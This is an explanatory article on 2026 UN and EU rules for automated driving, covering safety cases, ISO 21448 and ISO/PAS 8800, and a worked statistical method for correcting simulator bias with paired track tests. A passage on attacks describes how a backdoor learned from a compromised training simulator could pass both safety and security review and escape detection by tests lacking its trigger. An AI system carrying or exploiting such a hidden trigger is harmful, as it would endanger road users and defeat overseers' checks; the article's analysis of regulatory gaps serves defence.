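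In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

Neither regulation is automatically law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, so it is not in force as of early December. Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, and can decline by giving written notice, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks international vehicle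 rules, reports that NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

Both UN texts require a safety case, like the one Borg and colleagues wrote for their pedestrian brake. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. A meeting report posted on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page confirms that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

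A simulated result might enter a safety case like this:

- **Claim:** the car crashes after fewer than one cut-in in 100,000.
- **Evidence:** 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash.
- **Assumption:** real drivers cut in as sharply, and as often in each kind of weather, as the simulated ones.
- **Evidence for the assumption:** recordings from the roads where the car will operate.

If the assumption is written down, an assessor can challenge it. In the example, the assessor could ask how many of the recordings come from rainy nights. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), authorities will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

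UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports the same requirement for track and road tests. That makes sense, because a track test can also mislead, for instance if a foam pedestrian reflects radar differently from a person. An amendment proposed in June, listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) page, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

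The details are still unsettled. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment. Such a requirement could bind a manufacturer even though nobody has instructions for checking it. Credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins determine how much a simulated result can be relied on, but a November workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN regulations left them open, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

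Products like openpilot, which rely on an attentive driver, belong to a different category, driver control assistance systems. The United Nations regulation on these systems has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Triggering conditions and data in the ISO standards

The regulations leave much of the engineering method to industry standards. ISO 21448, on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Its central concept is the triggering condition, a circumstance that can make a fault-free system behave dangerously, such as low sun shining into a camera.

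The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must evaluate the known triggering conditions, reduce the risk from them, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. This makes the noise-free and same-distribution assumptions harder to defend, because many triggering conditions are sensor errors or situations missing from the data. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the concept of triggering conditions to choose the dimensions of their J-turn grid. Their list left out sensing errors, actuator faults and other road users, so the grid cannot support claims about them.

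ISO 21448 is mainly about how the whole system behaves. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and also covers the data used for training and testing. The developer derives requirements for a dataset from the safety requirements of the function, then checks the dataset for shortcomings that could lead to a hazard. The properties to consider include completeness and representativeness.

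Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a pedestrian in a wheelchair appears in one street scene in 50,000. A representative set of 100,000 scenes would contain about two such pedestrians, too few to learn from. A developer can generate 5,000 more in a simulator, which makes the data more complete but makes wheelchairs appear at about 2,400 times their real frequency. The enlarged set is fine for training, but to estimate a failure rate, the developer has to weight the results back to real frequencies, as in importance sampling.

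Hodge and colleagues say that a safety argument about data must address completeness, robustness, accuracy and balance. They also call for separate training and verification data, but two sets from the same simulator will both lack whatever it leaves out.

### Attacks come under different rules

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. UN Regulation 155 covers them by requiring manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type. It also covers supplier risks, and its list of threats includes parts or supplies compromised to enable an attack. A compromised simulator could fit that description, but the regulation does not list simulators or training data as a route of attack.

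One sentence in the EU simulation rules comes close to addressing sabotage. If a manufacturer relies on outside organisations or products for its simulation toolchain, it must explain why it trusts the "quality and integrity" of what they supply. That would include a free simulator downloaded from the internet. But the sentence appears among provisions on the simulation team's experience and expertise, which suggests that its drafters were more concerned about incompetence than sabotage. It also applies only to the toolchain used for validation.

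The European Commission's 2026 amendment is broader. It requires manufacturers to have arrangements with any organisation involved in developing the driving system, to ensure that the organisation's safety management meets the required standard. A company that sells a training simulator plausibly counts. It is less clear whether an anonymous group that publishes one for free does, and the manufacturer may have nobody to sign an arrangement with.

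A backdoor can pass both safety and security review. The safety engineers test the policy in ordinary scenarios, where it drives well. The security engineers confirm that the car runs exactly the software the manufacturer released, but the policy learned the planted behaviour before release. To find the backdoor, one of the two teams would have to examine the training process.

| Text | Noise | Distribution shift | Attacks | Training data or test tools |
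|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU simulation rules | Sensor noise and model uncertainty | Match with the operational design domain | "Integrity" of outside inputs | Test tools |
| UN Regulation 185 | Credibility of test environments | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios | Requires cybersecurity measures | Test environments; training through general safety management |
| ISO 21448 | Sensor limits as triggering conditions | Search for unknown hazards | Excluded | Behaviour of the whole system |
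| ISO/PAS 8800 | Accuracy of data | Completeness and representativeness | Largely left to security standards | Both |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not covered | Not covered | Vehicle, its systems and suppliers | Neither by name |

Some governments want to close the gap in the rules on training data. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside their safety and cybersecurity systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The AI management system would cover the data's whole life cycle, model development, and changes after release. The UN working group that heard the proposal plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

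### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

The EU rules require a comparison between simulator and reality but do not prescribe how to use it in an estimate. A simple method is to run many scenarios in simulation only, and a few both in simulation and in reality:

estimate = mean of all simulated results + mean of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The second term measures any error in the simulated mean. If both sets of scenarios come from the distribution of interest, the simulator's bias cancels out on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

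Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how often its car gets dangerously close to a vehicle that cuts in. In 10,000 simulated cut-ins, the car gets too close in 400, or 4%. The manufacturer then draws another 200 cut-ins from the same distribution and runs each one both on a test track and in the simulator.

| | Too close on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Too close in simulation | 8 | 2 |
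| Safe in simulation | 6 | 184 |

The simulator missed six dangerous cases and marked as dangerous two that were safe on the track, so the mean difference is (6 − 2)/200, or 2%. Adding this to the simulator's 4% failure rate on the large set gives an estimate of 6%. The track results alone give 14/200, or 7%. The paired estimate is lower because the 200 cut-ins happened to be slightly harder than average. The simulator marked 5% of them as dangerous, compared with 4% of the large set.

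The variance of the estimate is

Var(simulated)/N + Var(real − simulated)/n

where N is the number of simulation-only runs and n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 simulated runs the first term is negligible. In the example, the 95% margin is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the track results alone. Reaching 2.8 points without the simulator would take about 320 track tests instead of 200.

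The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenarios as the real car. If real and simulated results have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for there to be any gain. If none of the ten simulated failures in the example had occurred in the same scenarios as the 14 real ones, the margin would have grown to 4.8 points, and the manufacturer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

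A refinement called control variates weights the simulator's contribution according to the correlation, so a useless simulator gets a weight near zero and does little harm. Prediction-powered inference applies the same kind of correction to a machine-learning model's predictions. Chen and Weng's method has a similar purpose.

The same-distribution assumption now applies to the paired scenarios. They have to represent the conditions of use, although simulated results no longer have to match real ones. Suppose the manufacturer ran all 200 pairs on a dry track, a fifth of real cut-ins happen in rain, and the simulator understates the rate by 10 percentage points in rain and 2 in dry conditions. The true rate is then 4% + 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 7.6%. Running more dry pairs would narrow the margin of error around the 6% estimate but wouldn't correct it. Pairs that don't contain a backdoor's trigger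 also won't reveal the backdoor.

Crashes are a harder case because they are rare. If 200 pairs contain no disagreement, the correction is zero and the simulated crash rate stays the same. But by the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a real crash in up to 1.5% of scenarios, which is 1,500 times a claimed rate of one in 100,000. Lowering this bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 pairs without a missed crash, and each pair requires a real trip that the simulation was supposed to replace.

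Near misses are more common than crashes, so paired tests can provide more evidence about them. The European Commission has tested near-miss indicators on US recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Both are useful warning signs, but estimating an automated car's crash rate from them requires knowing how often its near misses become crashes, which may differ from the rate for human drivers.

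### Too few road miles, too few comparisons

Supporters of simulation argue that there is no practical alternative. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 km/h would take 5.7 years to cover the 300 million crash-free kilometres needed to support a claim of one crash per 100 million kilometres, and a software update could force them to start again. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, calls simulation an essential pillar of the safety case. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but regulators have also included simulation in the rules, alongside track and road tests.

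Critics reply that validation covers only the conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with real tests. Matching 200 track tests shows that a simulator is accurate in situations safe enough to stage, but the crashes that matter may come from situations nobody thought of. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA welcomes the UN rules but describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

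Critics of simulation are right about crash rates. Running a simulator more often doesn't add comparisons with real driving, and the number of those comparisons limits how well it can estimate the rate of rare events. Supporters have the better case on finding faults, because a failure in a validated simulator is worth fixing whatever its exact frequency, and many hazardous scenarios would be too dangerous to stage on a road. A safety case would make the best use of both kinds of evidence by using simulation to find failures and real driving to bound their rate.

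The EU rules require some of that real evidence after approval. Manufacturers must report critical occurrences, such as collisions with injuries, without delay, and submit a yearly report on how the system performs in use. With a small fleet, it may take years to learn much about rare crashes from these reports.

Software updates make the wait longer. The Dutch proposal is meant to avoid a new approval each time a manufacturer updates its model, which would let safety improvements reach cars sooner. But in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, retraining the controller made the car crash more often even though its emergency brake was unchanged, so mileage from an old version is weak evidence for the safety of a new one.
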